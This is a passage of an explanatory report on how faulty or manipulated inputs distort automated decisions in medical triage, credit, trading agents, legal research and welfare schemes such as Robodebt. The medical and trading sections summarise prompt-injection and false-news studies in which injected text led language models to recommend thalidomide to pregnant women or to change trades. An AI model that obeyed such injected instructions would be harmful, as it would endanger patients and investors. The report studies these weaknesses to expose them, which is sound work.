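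More disturbingly, true but irrelevant information stopped the service from displaying a crisis helpline. One case described a man who had thought about taking an overdose. The service displayed the helpline in all 16 versions that gave only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 that added normal laboratory results, which don't show whether someone is at risk of suicide.

### How much of the error comes from the test?

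Ramaswamy and colleagues' best-known result is that ChatGPT Health gave advice that was not urgent enough in 51.6 per cent of emergencies. This figure comes from 64 responses about two conditions, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of textbook emergencies, such as stroke, the service made no such error in 128 responses.

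The prompt also made the service choose one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of these restrictions in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. In one asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to give a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. But across Ramaswamy and colleagues' 60 cases, results were slightly worse with free text than with the original format. On the four emergency cases, six other models gave insufficiently urgent advice 17 per cent of the time in the original format and 50 per cent in free text. All the free-text errors were advice to see a doctor the same day, which ranked below emergency care on the scoring scale. In 60 per cent of the free-text answers, the model told the patient to seek more urgent care if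 some further fact was true.

A single-message test can't show what happens when the patient supplies that fact. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so its true rate of missed emergencies remains uncertain.

Newer models still make such errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared models' answers to questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 8 per cent of high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16 per cent and Grok 4.1 in 22 per cent. Each percentage is based on only 50 responses.

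### Hidden instructions in a medical conversation

Patients who give a slanted account usually believe it, but an attacker can change the model's input without the patient's knowledge. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) tested this form of prompt injection on three inexpensive general-purpose models. They simulated 216 conversations about 12 medical problems and injected text into half of them.

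The models gave the unsafe recommendation the attacker wanted in 102 of the 108 injected conversations (94.4 per cent), compared with 4 of the 108 conversations without an injection. The attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time at every level of harm. The unsafe recommendations included opioids for minor pain and, for pregnant women, drugs that cause severe birth defects. In 75 of the injected conversations, the unsafe advice persisted when the patient asked a follow-up question.

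Stronger models did little better in a small additional test. Lee and colleagues tried to make them recommend thalidomide, which causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended it in all five attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four of five. None of the models recommended it without the attack.

The additional test assumed that malicious software was already running in the patient's browser and altering messages before they reached the model. Software with that much control might also be able to rewrite the answer on the screen, whichever model produced it. The result is therefore better evidence that the models failed to reject dangerous instructions than that such attacks are likely. Access to the drug also matters, because a patient still needs a prescription for thalidomide, while anyone can buy red ginseng. Every attack that promoted ginseng succeeded,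 including those aimed at patients with cancer or internal bleeding, who might delay proper treatment.

### What has reached patients?

Lopez, Zuo, Ramaswamy, Lee and their colleagues all measured answers to written or simulated cases. Bean and colleagues used real people, but none of them had the illness in question. These experiments and Alber and colleagues' work on poisoned training data show that bad inputs can produce dangerous advice, although none of the studies documents an injured patient. The bixonimania hoax reached real chatbot users, but no one has counted how many people sought or missed treatment because of it.

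In 2025, doctors in Seattle described a 60-year-old man who had replaced the table salt in his diet with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. He developed bromide poisoning, with paranoia and hallucinations, and spent three weeks in hospital. His doctors could not see his conversation, but when they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide but no question about their purpose. Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, so a missing purpose may explain the advice the man received, but nobody can be sure without his conversation.

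*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) looked for studies that had followed real patients using triage software in general practice or similar settings. It found only four eligible studies, all of older tools with fixed rules and none of an LLM or any other machine learning system. The tools gave advice that was not urgent enough in between 2 and 17.2 per cent of assessments, although the studies differed in how they defined "not urgent enough".

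None of the four studies systematically assessed whether patients came to harm. One team reviewed 21 critical cases and found no threat to safety, and another reported that none of the 14 recommendations that were not urgent enough involved life-threatening symptoms. Three studies recorded patients' age and sex, and one recorded race and insurance, but none checked whether the software was less accurate for some groups than for others. A disparity like the one Obermeyer and colleagues found could therefore have gone unnoticed.

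## How do bad inputs distort lending and investment decisions?

When a lender wrongly refuses an applicant, the applicant cannot prove the lender mistaken by repaying the loan. Accurate and complete records are therefore very important.

### From a credit file to a decision

In the US, three national credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) collect reports from lenders and debt collectors on what people owe and whether they pay on time. Each bureau matches each report to a person, using details such as name, address and date of birth, and adds it to that person's file. A scoring model then calculates a credit score from the file, typically based on missed payments, debts compared with credit limits, the age of the accounts and recent applications for credit. The lender may refuse anyone below a certain score, or combine the score with income and other facts to set an interest rate.

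A wrong entry, such as a payment marked late that arrived on time, lowers the credit score. A merged file combines the records of two people, perhaps a father and son with the same name and address. Every entry may be true of one of them, so checking each debt with the lender that reported it may not expose the mistake. A thin file may contain no errors, but it has too little history to score reliably.

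An error can also cost money when the lender approves the loan. Suppose a lender makes one-year loans, recovers nothing after a default and needs an average return of c. If p is the probability of default, it must charge an interest rate r such that

(1 − p)(1 + r) = 1 + c

With c at 4 per cent, a borrower with a 2 per cent default risk pays 6.1 per cent interest. If a wrong entry raises the estimated risk to 8 per cent, the rate becomes 13.0 per cent. On a loan of 20,000 euros, the error costs the borrower almost 1,400 euros.

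### Noisier scores for some borrowers

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured how much less informative credit scores are for some groups of Americans than for others. They combined anonymised TransUnion files on 50 million people with property records, details of mortgage lenders and a marketing data set that included socio-economic characteristics. Rejected applicants have no mortgage to default on, which is another example of the selective-labels problem, so the researchers checked whether these people defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. Among approved applicants, defaults on those debts closely tracked mortgage defaults.

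The main measure of the credit scores' accuracy was AUC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was 7 to 9 per cent lower for minority or low-income mortgage applicants than for others.

A badly designed model or poor data could cause this gap. Blattner and Nelson tested the first explanation by training a separate model for each group and by giving disadvantaged groups more weight in a shared model. Neither change narrowed the gap much, even with machine learning and hundreds of details from each file. Differences in the files, including short histories, few types of account and past defaults, explained about half of the gap. The rest was concentrated among people with no recorded default. Blattner and Nelson suggest that lenders report defaults differently across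 groups and that default may be inherently harder to predict in some groups.

The researchers also built a model of mortgage lending. To estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid, they used the fact that banks lend more freely just before regulators examine their service to local communities. The extra borrowers in those periods resemble applicants the banks would otherwise narrowly reject. According to the model, the random error in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as for other applicants.

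A simplified version shows how noise alone can lead to a refusal. Let μ be the average creditworthiness of a group, s an applicant's score, V the variance of true creditworthiness within the group and E the variance of the score's error. If both follow normal distributions, the lender's best estimate of the applicant's creditworthiness is

μ + w(s − μ), where w = V / (V + E)

Suppose two groups have the same average, 600, and the same V. In the first group, E equals V, so w is 0.5 and the lender's estimate for an applicant who scores 700 is 650. In the second group, the standard deviation of the error is 2.2 times as large, so E is 4.84 times V, w is 0.17, and the estimate for the same score is 617. A lender that requires an estimate of at least 640 approves the first applicant and refuses the second, although they have the same score and their groups are equally creditworthy on average.

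A fairer algorithm can't supply the missing information. If a lender lowered its threshold for people with noisy scores, it would approve more people who can repay but also more who can't. To tell them apart, it needs more evidence, such as a reliable record of rent payments. Blattner and Nelson estimate that equally precise scores would close about half of the gap in mortgage approvals. Their estimate comes from a simulation that leaves out how lenders set prices, and the study covers only one older score, VantageScore 3.0.

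Loan refusals help keep credit files thin, because someone who can't get a loan this year can't build a repayment record with it and will have less evidence to offer lenders next year.

### What complaints reveal about errors

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received more than 6.6 million complaints in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). About 5.8 million of these concerned credit reports or similar consumer reports. Incorrect information was the most common issue. People disputed balances, payment histories, bankruptcies and debts they did not recognise, and many blamed identity theft. Some reported that they had lost a job or a flat because of errors.

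These figures are a poor guide to how many files contain errors. One person can complain about as many as four companies in a single submission. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also attributes part of the growth to social media influencers, AI tools that file complaints for people, and businesses that dispute accurate entries to raise their clients' scores. Companies returned about 470,000 of the 2025 complaints because they suspected the consumer of fraud, but one national credit bureau returned more than 90 per cent of those.

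The number of corrections does not establish how accurate credit files are, either. Companies closed 40 per cent of credit-reporting complaints with some non-monetary relief, which can mean a correction to the file. But ProPublica found that TransUnion's relief rate began to fall sharply in the summer of 2025, and that by October the company was granting relief about half as often as before. The accuracy of its files is unlikely to have changed that quickly, so the rate probably reflects how the company handles complaints as much as how accurate its files are.

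Measuring how often credit files contain errors requires a sample of people who check their files whether or not they have a grievance. The US Federal Trade Commission studied such a sample of 1,001 consumers and published the results in 2012. About a quarter found at least one error that might affect their score, 13 per cent had a score change after a dispute, and about 5 per cent moved into a better risk category. The results are old, but an error rate can't be calculated from complaints, even millions of them.

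### Invented borrowers and mislabelled fraud

Some false credit files are created deliberately. In synthetic identity fraud, a criminal combines real and invented details to create a borrower who doesn't exist. The criminal takes out small amounts of credit in that name and repays punctually, sometimes for years, then borrows as much as possible and disappears. The US Federal Reserve described this practice in 2019, citing an industry estimate that it had cost US lenders $6 billion in 2016.

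A credit history patiently built under a false identity is a form of data poisoning, because its purpose is to make any lender that consults the file approve a large loan. Every payment in it may be genuine, so a model that examines only payments cannot detect that the identity is false.

The fraud can also corrupt the data used to train the next model. Because the borrower is invented, no real customer reports a stolen identity, and the lender may record the loss as an ordinary default. Suppose 100 of the accounts a lender writes off belonged to invented people, and its investigators recognise only 40 of them. The next fraud model is then trained on 40 examples labelled as fraud and 60 mislabelled as genuine customers. If the mix of frauds stays the same, and the model catches 36 of every 40 frauds of the recognised type but none of the other type, the lender's records will show a detection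 rate of 90 per cent when the true rate is 36 per cent.

The credit model counts the 60 unrecognised frauds as defaults by real people. Invented borrowers often have new credit files with few accounts, so the model may learn to treat such files as riskier. It would then overstate the risk of lending to real borrowers with similar files, such as young people and recent immigrants.

The fraudsters want the money and may not care how the lender labels their accounts, so this second effect is usually an accident. There is much less evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a lender's training data. NIST lists three real targets of poisoning, and none was a lender, though banks have good reasons not to publicise such an attack.

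### False news and trading agents

False news could move markets within minutes long before LLMs. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, cite an estimate that the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost 136 billion dollars within three minutes. Prices recovered within minutes once the report proved false. Commentators blamed programs that traded on headlines, but people sold too, and it is hard to separate the effects of the two.

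Slower manipulation also works on human readers. The University of Colorado Boulder (2025) describes a case in which people who had bet that shares in Farmland Partners, a US property company, would fall published a false report about the company, and the price fell.

Investors can now connect LLM-based agents to their brokerage accounts. Wang and Saxena tested how such an agent responds to invented news. Their main agent used GPT-4o-mini, an older and inexpensive model. It received prices, technical indicators and news for one of 15 US stocks and had to buy, sell or hold. They added one false news item and counted the attack as successful if the agent changed its action or the number of shares. The agent's decision never changed in 150 runs without an added item.

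Invented information changed 62 per cent of decisions, compared with 14 per cent for text that tried to give the agent new instructions. Wang and Saxena explain that the agent's task is to act on news, so it can follow a false report without breaking any of its rules. In one case, removing the wording that made a false report sound like authoritative breaking news cut the attack's success rate from 100 per cent to zero, although the claim stayed the same.

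Stronger models gave limited protection. Five of the most effective attacks succeeded 65 per cent of the time against GPT-4o-mini, 44 per cent against GPT-4o and 45 per cent against GPT-5. In a separate test on three stocks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored false items labelled adversarial, but changed 46 per cent of its decisions when the same items looked like ordinary headlines. A laboratory test that labels its false data may therefore make a model look much safer than it is.

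The financial losses from such attacks are less clear. Three simulations replayed real share prices and compared an account's results with and without false inputs.

| Experiment | Simulated trading | Manipulation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | Six stocks, two months, $10,000 of equity | Repeated false good news | Average gain of $1,309 |
| Wang and Saxena | The same | Repeated false bad news | Average loss of $309 |
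| Yan and colleagues | About 100 Nasdaq stocks, one month, $5,000 | Coordinated false news | Return of 5.26% instead of 11.59% |
| Rizvani and colleagues | Price forecasts combined with news, 14 months | Headlines altered on one day | Returns about 3% lower on average, annual return up to 17.7 points lower |

The trades behind the gain in the first row were unsupported whether or not they made money, because false news made the agent buy. Most of the shares then happened to rise. Micron alone supplied almost two-thirds of the total gain, while the account that traded Apple ended 698 dollars worse off.

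In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) compared an agent that chose its own tools with one that followed fixed steps. They conclude that false news hardly affected the fixed-step agent, which returned 5.83 per cent. However, the same type of agent returned only about 1 per cent with clean data in their other experiments, so the right baseline for the 5.83 per cent is unclear. They report a single return for each condition and leave out trading fees.

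Falsifying the agent's record of its own holdings did far more damage. The record still listed shares the fixed-step agent had already sold, so the agent kept selling them, using borrowed stock. Prices rose, and it lost about 61 per cent of its money. An attacker would need access to the account software to do this, whereas false news only has to reach a source the agent reads.

*Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) describes altered headlines that looked normal to people but misled trading software. Some caused the software to miss which company the headline was about, and others contained invisible text that reversed the headline's apparent tone. The trading system remained profitable, so its owner might never have noticed the reduced profits.

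*AutoRedTrader* (2026) found that misinformation about Bitcoin was less effective when the agent also had to take past prices into account. This helps with claims that prices can contradict, but past prices can't show, for example, whether police arrested a chief executive last night.

None of these experiments documents a real investor's loss. In the simulations, the agents' orders did not move prices, and the researchers chose when and where the false items appeared. The experiments are good evidence that false news can change an agent's trades, but weak evidence of how much it would cost in a real market.

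An investor can also get false information with no attacker involved. For *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four recent AI agents write 1,440 research memos on 30 companies and checked 77,272 of the memos' financial claims against official sources. Depending on the agent, the sources contradicted only 1.17 to 1.77 per cent of the claims, but 37 to 41 per cent of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim.

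The average memo contained about 54 claims. If errors occurred independently, these rates would put at least one error in roughly 47 to 62 per cent of memos, so the errors must have clustered in some memos. A contradicted claim may be trivial, so the share of memos with bad advice could be much lower than four in ten. But one figure from the wrong year or in the wrong unit can make a risky company look safe and lead a cautious investor to buy unsuitable shares.

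### One source, many decisions

Suppose a creditworthy applicant approaches five banks, each of which wrongly refuses 5 per cent of such people. If the banks' errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse is 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million. If the errors all come from the same bureau file, the chance is one in twenty. In that case, the refusals look like five separate judgements to the applicant, and perhaps to the fifth bank, even though the same error caused them all.

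Financial markets have a similar problem. If n investors each misjudge a share's value with an error of variance σ², and ρ is the correlation between any two of their errors, the variance of their average error is

σ² [1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]

If 100 investors each make a typical error of 10 euros and their errors are independent, the errors mostly cancel out and the average is wrong by about 1 euro. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically wrong by about 7 euros, and adding more investors hardly helps.

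Using different LLMs doesn't necessarily make their errors independent. When Wang and Saxena gave the same false headlines to four models from three companies, between 46 and 72 per cent of each model's decisions changed. Using several agents doesn't necessarily help either. Three agents that read the same news and debated it were misled about as often as a single agent (74 per cent, compared with 75 per cent). The rate fell to 9 per cent when an extra agent combined three separate assessments, based on company fundamentals, price indicators and market mood, before a trading decision.

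Wang and Saxena argue that one false post could make thousands of agents trade in the same direction within seconds, leaving too few people to take the other side. They did not test this. In their simulation, one false item led an account to place orders worth about $16,000, so a thousand such accounts would trade $16 million. That is small compared with a normal day's trading in Apple, but it could sharply move the price of a company whose shares are rarely traded.

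Regulators have raised the same concern about ordinary weaknesses in data and models. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that flaws in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks, and so misprice and misallocate credit. In October the Financial Stability Board (2025), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, examined how much financial institutions rely on a few critical AI suppliers and how hard those suppliers would be to replace. According to a summary by the law firm Linklaters, the Board's proposed practices for institutions include managing data quality and concentration risks when they buy AI from others.

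These are warnings about what could happen, and regulators have little data to test them with. Bloomberg Law's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reports the board's view that monitoring is at an "early stage" and that limited data make market correlations and dependence on outside suppliers particularly hard to track. A regulator that doesn't know which firms use the same news feed, bureau or model can't estimate how many of them one corrupted source would mislead.

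## How do bad inputs affect legal work and decisions by public agencies?

A court judgment can become a bad source if a higher court later overrules it, even though its text stays the same. In common-law countries such as England and the US, lawyers argue from precedent, the earlier decisions that bind or guide later courts. Before relying on a case, a lawyer has to know which court decided it, whether that court's rulings bind the present one, and whether the case is still good law. An AI assistant that gets any of these wrong can write a persuasive argument for a rule that doesn't apply.

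### How a research tool finds the wrong law

Retrieval systems rank passages by how closely they match the subject of a query, so a case and the later judgment that overruled it can both rank highly. The later judgment often describes the old rule at length before rejecting it, so even the correct document contains statements of outdated law.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) found that research tools that law firms pay for can present overruled law as valid. In an answer about searching cars, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI presented the rule from the Californian case *Arturo D.* as valid and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, although *Lopez* overruled *Arturo D.* Because *Lopez* is a real case, a lawyer who checked only that it existed would have missed the error.

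Westlaw's research tool often stated a rule from an overruled case without citing any case for it. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software writes the statement first, then adds citations and leaves out any case that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, a feature meant to protect lawyers removed the citation that would have warned them but left the overruled rule in the answer.

Sometimes no relevant authority exists, but the search still returns its closest matches. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it described a real but obscure ruling by another judge. One of the parties in that case was named William Luther, which is probably why the search returned it.

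### What 202 questions revealed

For their main test, Magesh and colleagues publicly registered 202 questions before running them, so that they could not select questions the tools had answered badly. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned law that differs between places or had changed over time, 22 contained a mistaken premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers scored every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim, so the term covers more than invented cases. They counted refusals and correct statements without a source as incomplete.

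| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles written by its publisher's own lawyers, which explains why it so often failed to give a complete answer. Almost half of the complete answers it did give were wrong, although it looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the fourth column.

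Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, so Westlaw had more opportunities for error. If Lexis+ AI's answers were as long as Westlaw's and its error rate per word stayed the same, about 26 per cent of them would contain a hallucination (1 − 0.83^(350/219)). Length would therefore explain roughly half of the difference in hallucination rates between the two.

The researchers chose many of the questions to probe known weaknesses, so the percentages don't measure how often a lawyer's ordinary query goes wrong. The tests also ran between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon afterwards. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gives a range of 17 to 33 per cent, citing the paper's 2025 version, but those figures describe products tested more than two years earlier.

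Court records provide more recent evidence but no error rate. In *Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Westlaw product. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit warned that errors remain a risk "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

### Invented authorities in court

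Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-hallucinated material, usually citations to cases that don't exist. It held about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill reports that it had 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the US.

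Part of that increase may come from older decisions that Charlotin found later, so it is safer to compare cases by period. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports 574 US cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025, so the pace had roughly doubled. In the UK, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 cases in October, including suspected ones.

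Charlotin warns that the database does not track every fake citation. It omits those nobody noticed, and it includes warnings as well as punishments. The count cannot be converted into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI. People without a lawyer account for 885 of the US entries and lawyers for 587.

In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It said an admission and apology when they first corrected the filing might have reduced the penalty. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers deleted the fake cases from a filing but left the statements of law that the cases were supposed to support. A court in Oregon called this a cover-up. The penalties and fees came to $110,204.38, the largest sum in the database for a US case involving a lawyer.

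Prosecutors have made the same mistake. The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior crown prosecutor in England relied on an imaginary precedent before the High Court. The Guardian understood that the precedent came from an AI answer displayed in an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation unsatisfactory.

### Invention, misreading and bad material

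A fake case and an overruled one can damage an argument equally, but they have different causes. If no document contains the case, the model invented it. Legal Reader reports that LawDistrict, a company that sells legal documents, analysed 3,609 errors and found that 53 per cent were invented citations, 26 per cent were misdescriptions of real cases and 20 per cent were false quotations.

A legal AI tool may misdescribe a case because it retrieves the right judgment but misreads it. In an answer to Magesh and colleagues, for example, Westlaw's tool stated that a court had recognised players' ownership of digital goods in the game Second Life, when the court was only describing the defendant company's announcement. The retrieved material may also be out of date, as with *Arturo D.*, or the user's question may contain an error. One user asked Ask Practical Law AI about Justice Ginsburg's dissent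 from the US decision that legalised same-sex marriage. She had joined the majority, but the tool's answer treated the dissent as real and added more false information.

Checking that every cited case exists catches invented cases but few other errors. To catch the rest, a lawyer has to read each judgment and check how later courts treated it.

Courts rarely establish which of these happened, because they rarely learn which tool the lawyer used. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that general chatbots were the most common source of false filings. But Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the database's 587 US entries involving lawyers. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. Lawyers in trouble may also be more willing to name a respected legal product than a free chatbot.

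### When the judge's own order is false

Invented material has also entered court orders. In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law that restricts diversity programmes in schools and colleges. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* that an appeals court later found that the order listed 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, attributed to the law four phrases it does not contain, and cited statements from four people who may not exist. Wingate explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity on an early draft, which did not go through the usual review.

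The state pointed out errors within two days. Wingate replaced the order, but the corrected version still cited an appeals court case that does not exist. The news outlet Mississippi Today publicly questioned the citation the same month. In October 2026 the appeals court cancelled his later injunction and gave the case to another judge. Its reasons included the fabrications and its finding that he had misread Supreme Court precedent.

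Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports a second example, in which an Oklahoma state judge acknowledged that he had used ChatGPT for research and that his order cited two nonexistent cases.

Orders like these can become sources for later research, and so can the decisions that expose them, because a court usually has to name a fake case to condemn it. UNC Law Library discusses how legal databases already represent such hallucinated authorities. A research tool that cuts judgments into short passages could retrieve the fake citation without the court's warning, just as Lexis+ AI took an old rule from the judgment that abolished it. This would resemble retrieval poisoning, except that nobody would have planted the citation to mislead the tool.

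This danger is inferred from how retrieval works. A researcher could test it the way the bixonimania answers were tested, by asking current tools about fake cases that have already been exposed and about newly invented ones.

Removing an order that contains false statements from the record is a poor remedy. Judge Wingate removed his original order from public view and refused to restore it. The appeals court could examine it only because the state had attached a copy to a later filing.

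### One answer on a prisoner's form

Criminal justice agencies also use software that scores people. COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment, turns questionnaire answers into scores on a ten-point scale. Its manufacturer treats the weight of each answer as a trade secret. New York's parole board consults these scores when deciding whether to release prisoners before their sentences end.

Washington Monthly (2017) describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, who was convicted of murder in a New York court for his part in an armed robbery when he was sixteen. Twenty-six years later, he had taken college classes, trained service dogs for wounded veterans and gone ten years without breaking a prison rule. In July 2016 the parole board refused to release him, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct among its concerns.

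The questionnaire covers misconduct twice, first through the prisoner's official disciplinary record and again in question 19, which the evaluator answers: "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?" Rodríguez's evaluator had answered yes. Rodríguez could see the answer but not calculate its effect, so he compared his form with those of other prisoners. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. Another man's answer on that question changed from yes to no after a reassessment, and his score fell from 8 to 1.

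This was strong evidence that the answer mattered, though the second man's score does not show exactly what Rodríguez's would have been. In September 2016 a member of the prison staff agreed in writing that the answer should be changed, but nobody changed it. Rodríguez complained formally, and in January 2017 he went before the board again with the same high score. The board granted him parole.

The wrong answer may have kept Rodríguez in prison for six more months, but nobody can be sure. The board could depart from the score, as its second decision shows. Heller, Green and colleagues (2021) found in *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* that in 90 per cent of sampled interviews the board refused parole at least partly because of the original crime. The board also refused some people with low COMPAS scores. Rodríguez's case does establish how hard the error was to correct, even after he had found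 it, shown that it mattered and persuaded the staff. A legal right to contest a decision would not have revealed how much weight question 19 carried.

Police software can repeat errors in police records on a larger scale. Washington Monthly also describes how independent researchers reconstructed PredPol, which predicts where crime will occur. They showed that even if crime were spread evenly across a city, the software would send officers to areas that already dominated police databases. The officers would then record more crime there, and the new records would seem to confirm the prediction. Recorded crime is a proxy label for actual crime, and it leaves out the crimes that police never saw.

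### Robodebt: a yearly income cut into fortnights

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Recipients report their earnings every fortnight because their benefit depends on what they earned in that fortnight, but the tax office holds only a yearly total. The system spread this total evenly across the fortnights, a method known as income averaging. As The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* explains, it then compared the result with the reported earnings and issued a debt notice, without human oversight, if the comparison suggested an overpayment.

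Suppose someone earns 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, loses the job and correctly claims benefit for the second half. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the full benefit is 600 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 200 dollars in that fortnight.

| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each of 13 fortnights in work | $2,000 | $1,000 |
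| Earnings in each of 13 fortnights on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due in each fortnight on benefit | $600 | $200 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | 13 × $400 = $5,200 |

Let b(y) be the benefit due on earnings of y in one fortnight, yᵢ the true earnings in fortnight i, and Y the income for the year. If the person reported everything correctly, the false debt is

D = Σ [b(yᵢ) − b(Y/26)], summed over the fortnights on benefit

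Averaging income is certain to produce no error only if the person earned the same amount every fortnight. It is therefore least accurate for people who move in and out of work, who are also the most likely to need a benefit for part of the year.

The yearly total is accurate, but it can't establish a debt because it doesn't show when the person earned the money. At most, it could justify an inquiry. The person in the example would owe the full 7,800 dollars if they had earned all 26,000 dollars while on benefit, and nothing if they had earned it all before the claim. The tax figure is consistent with both cases and everything between them. Payslips would show the correct amount, and the government already held the person's own fortnightly reports, which the scheme overrode with an estimate.

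Mortgage Business reports that the government raised 1.73 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that it wrongly recovered more than 750 million dollars from 381,000 of them, an average of about 2,000 dollars each. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. The figures differ partly because some people received a demand but never paid.

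Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunals rejected income averaging in numerous decisions while the Robodebt scheme continued. The Federal Court ruled it unlawful in 2019, and that November the government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone. In 2020 the government reduced all debts based on averaging to zero and agreed to a 1.2 billion dollar settlement with the victims.

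In July 2023, a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, published its findings on Robodebt, calling it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard evidence that officials had ignored advice about the scheme's legality, and heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. In a sealed chapter, it referred several people for possible civil or criminal proceedings, according to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023).

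Robodebt applied a fixed rule and involved no machine learning, so anyone who knew the rule could have found the fault with simple arithmetic. The same mistake would be harder to see in a trained model if its developers filled in missing fortnightly earnings with an average, because the average would be one input among hundreds. An agency could also carry the error into a model by using Robodebt's debts as labels to train a fraud detector, which would then learn to associate irregular work with overpayment. As with a lender's mislabelled frauds, tests against the same faulty labels would make the detector look accurate.

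### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) began deciding whether people who had claimed unemployment benefit were guilty of fraud. Fraud depends on what a person knew and intended, which payment records rarely show. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024) reports that the state later acknowledged that no human had double-checked the computer's conclusions, and that it had imposed large penalties automatically.

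InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that the state admitted a 93 per cent error rate for fraud findings that no human reviewed. At that time, the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings were false, or about 40 per cent. Both figures can be true because the 50,000 included findings that people had reviewed. If all 20,000 false findings were unreviewed, a 93 per cent error rate would imply about 21,500 unreviewed findings. The lower error rate among the rest does not prove that reviewers caught automated errors, since they may have handled different kinds of case.

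The accused lost wages, tax refunds and other assets before they had a fair chance to respond. They sued in 2015. In January 2024, a court approved a settlement of US$20 million for about 3,000 of them (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

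## How do bad inputs affect hiring and other employment decisions?

The people Michigan accused of fraud eventually learned of the accusation and could contest it. A job applicant whom software ranks too low usually gets a standard rejection or no reply, so neither the applicant nor the employer learns of the error.

### From résumé to interview

Suppose a bookkeeper applies for a job with a résumé that lists employers in the left column and dates in the right. The employer's software parses the résumé, which means it extracts the text and sorts it into fields such as skills, job titles and years of experience. If it reads the whole left column before the right one, it can't match her jobs to their dates, so it can't calculate her years of experience.

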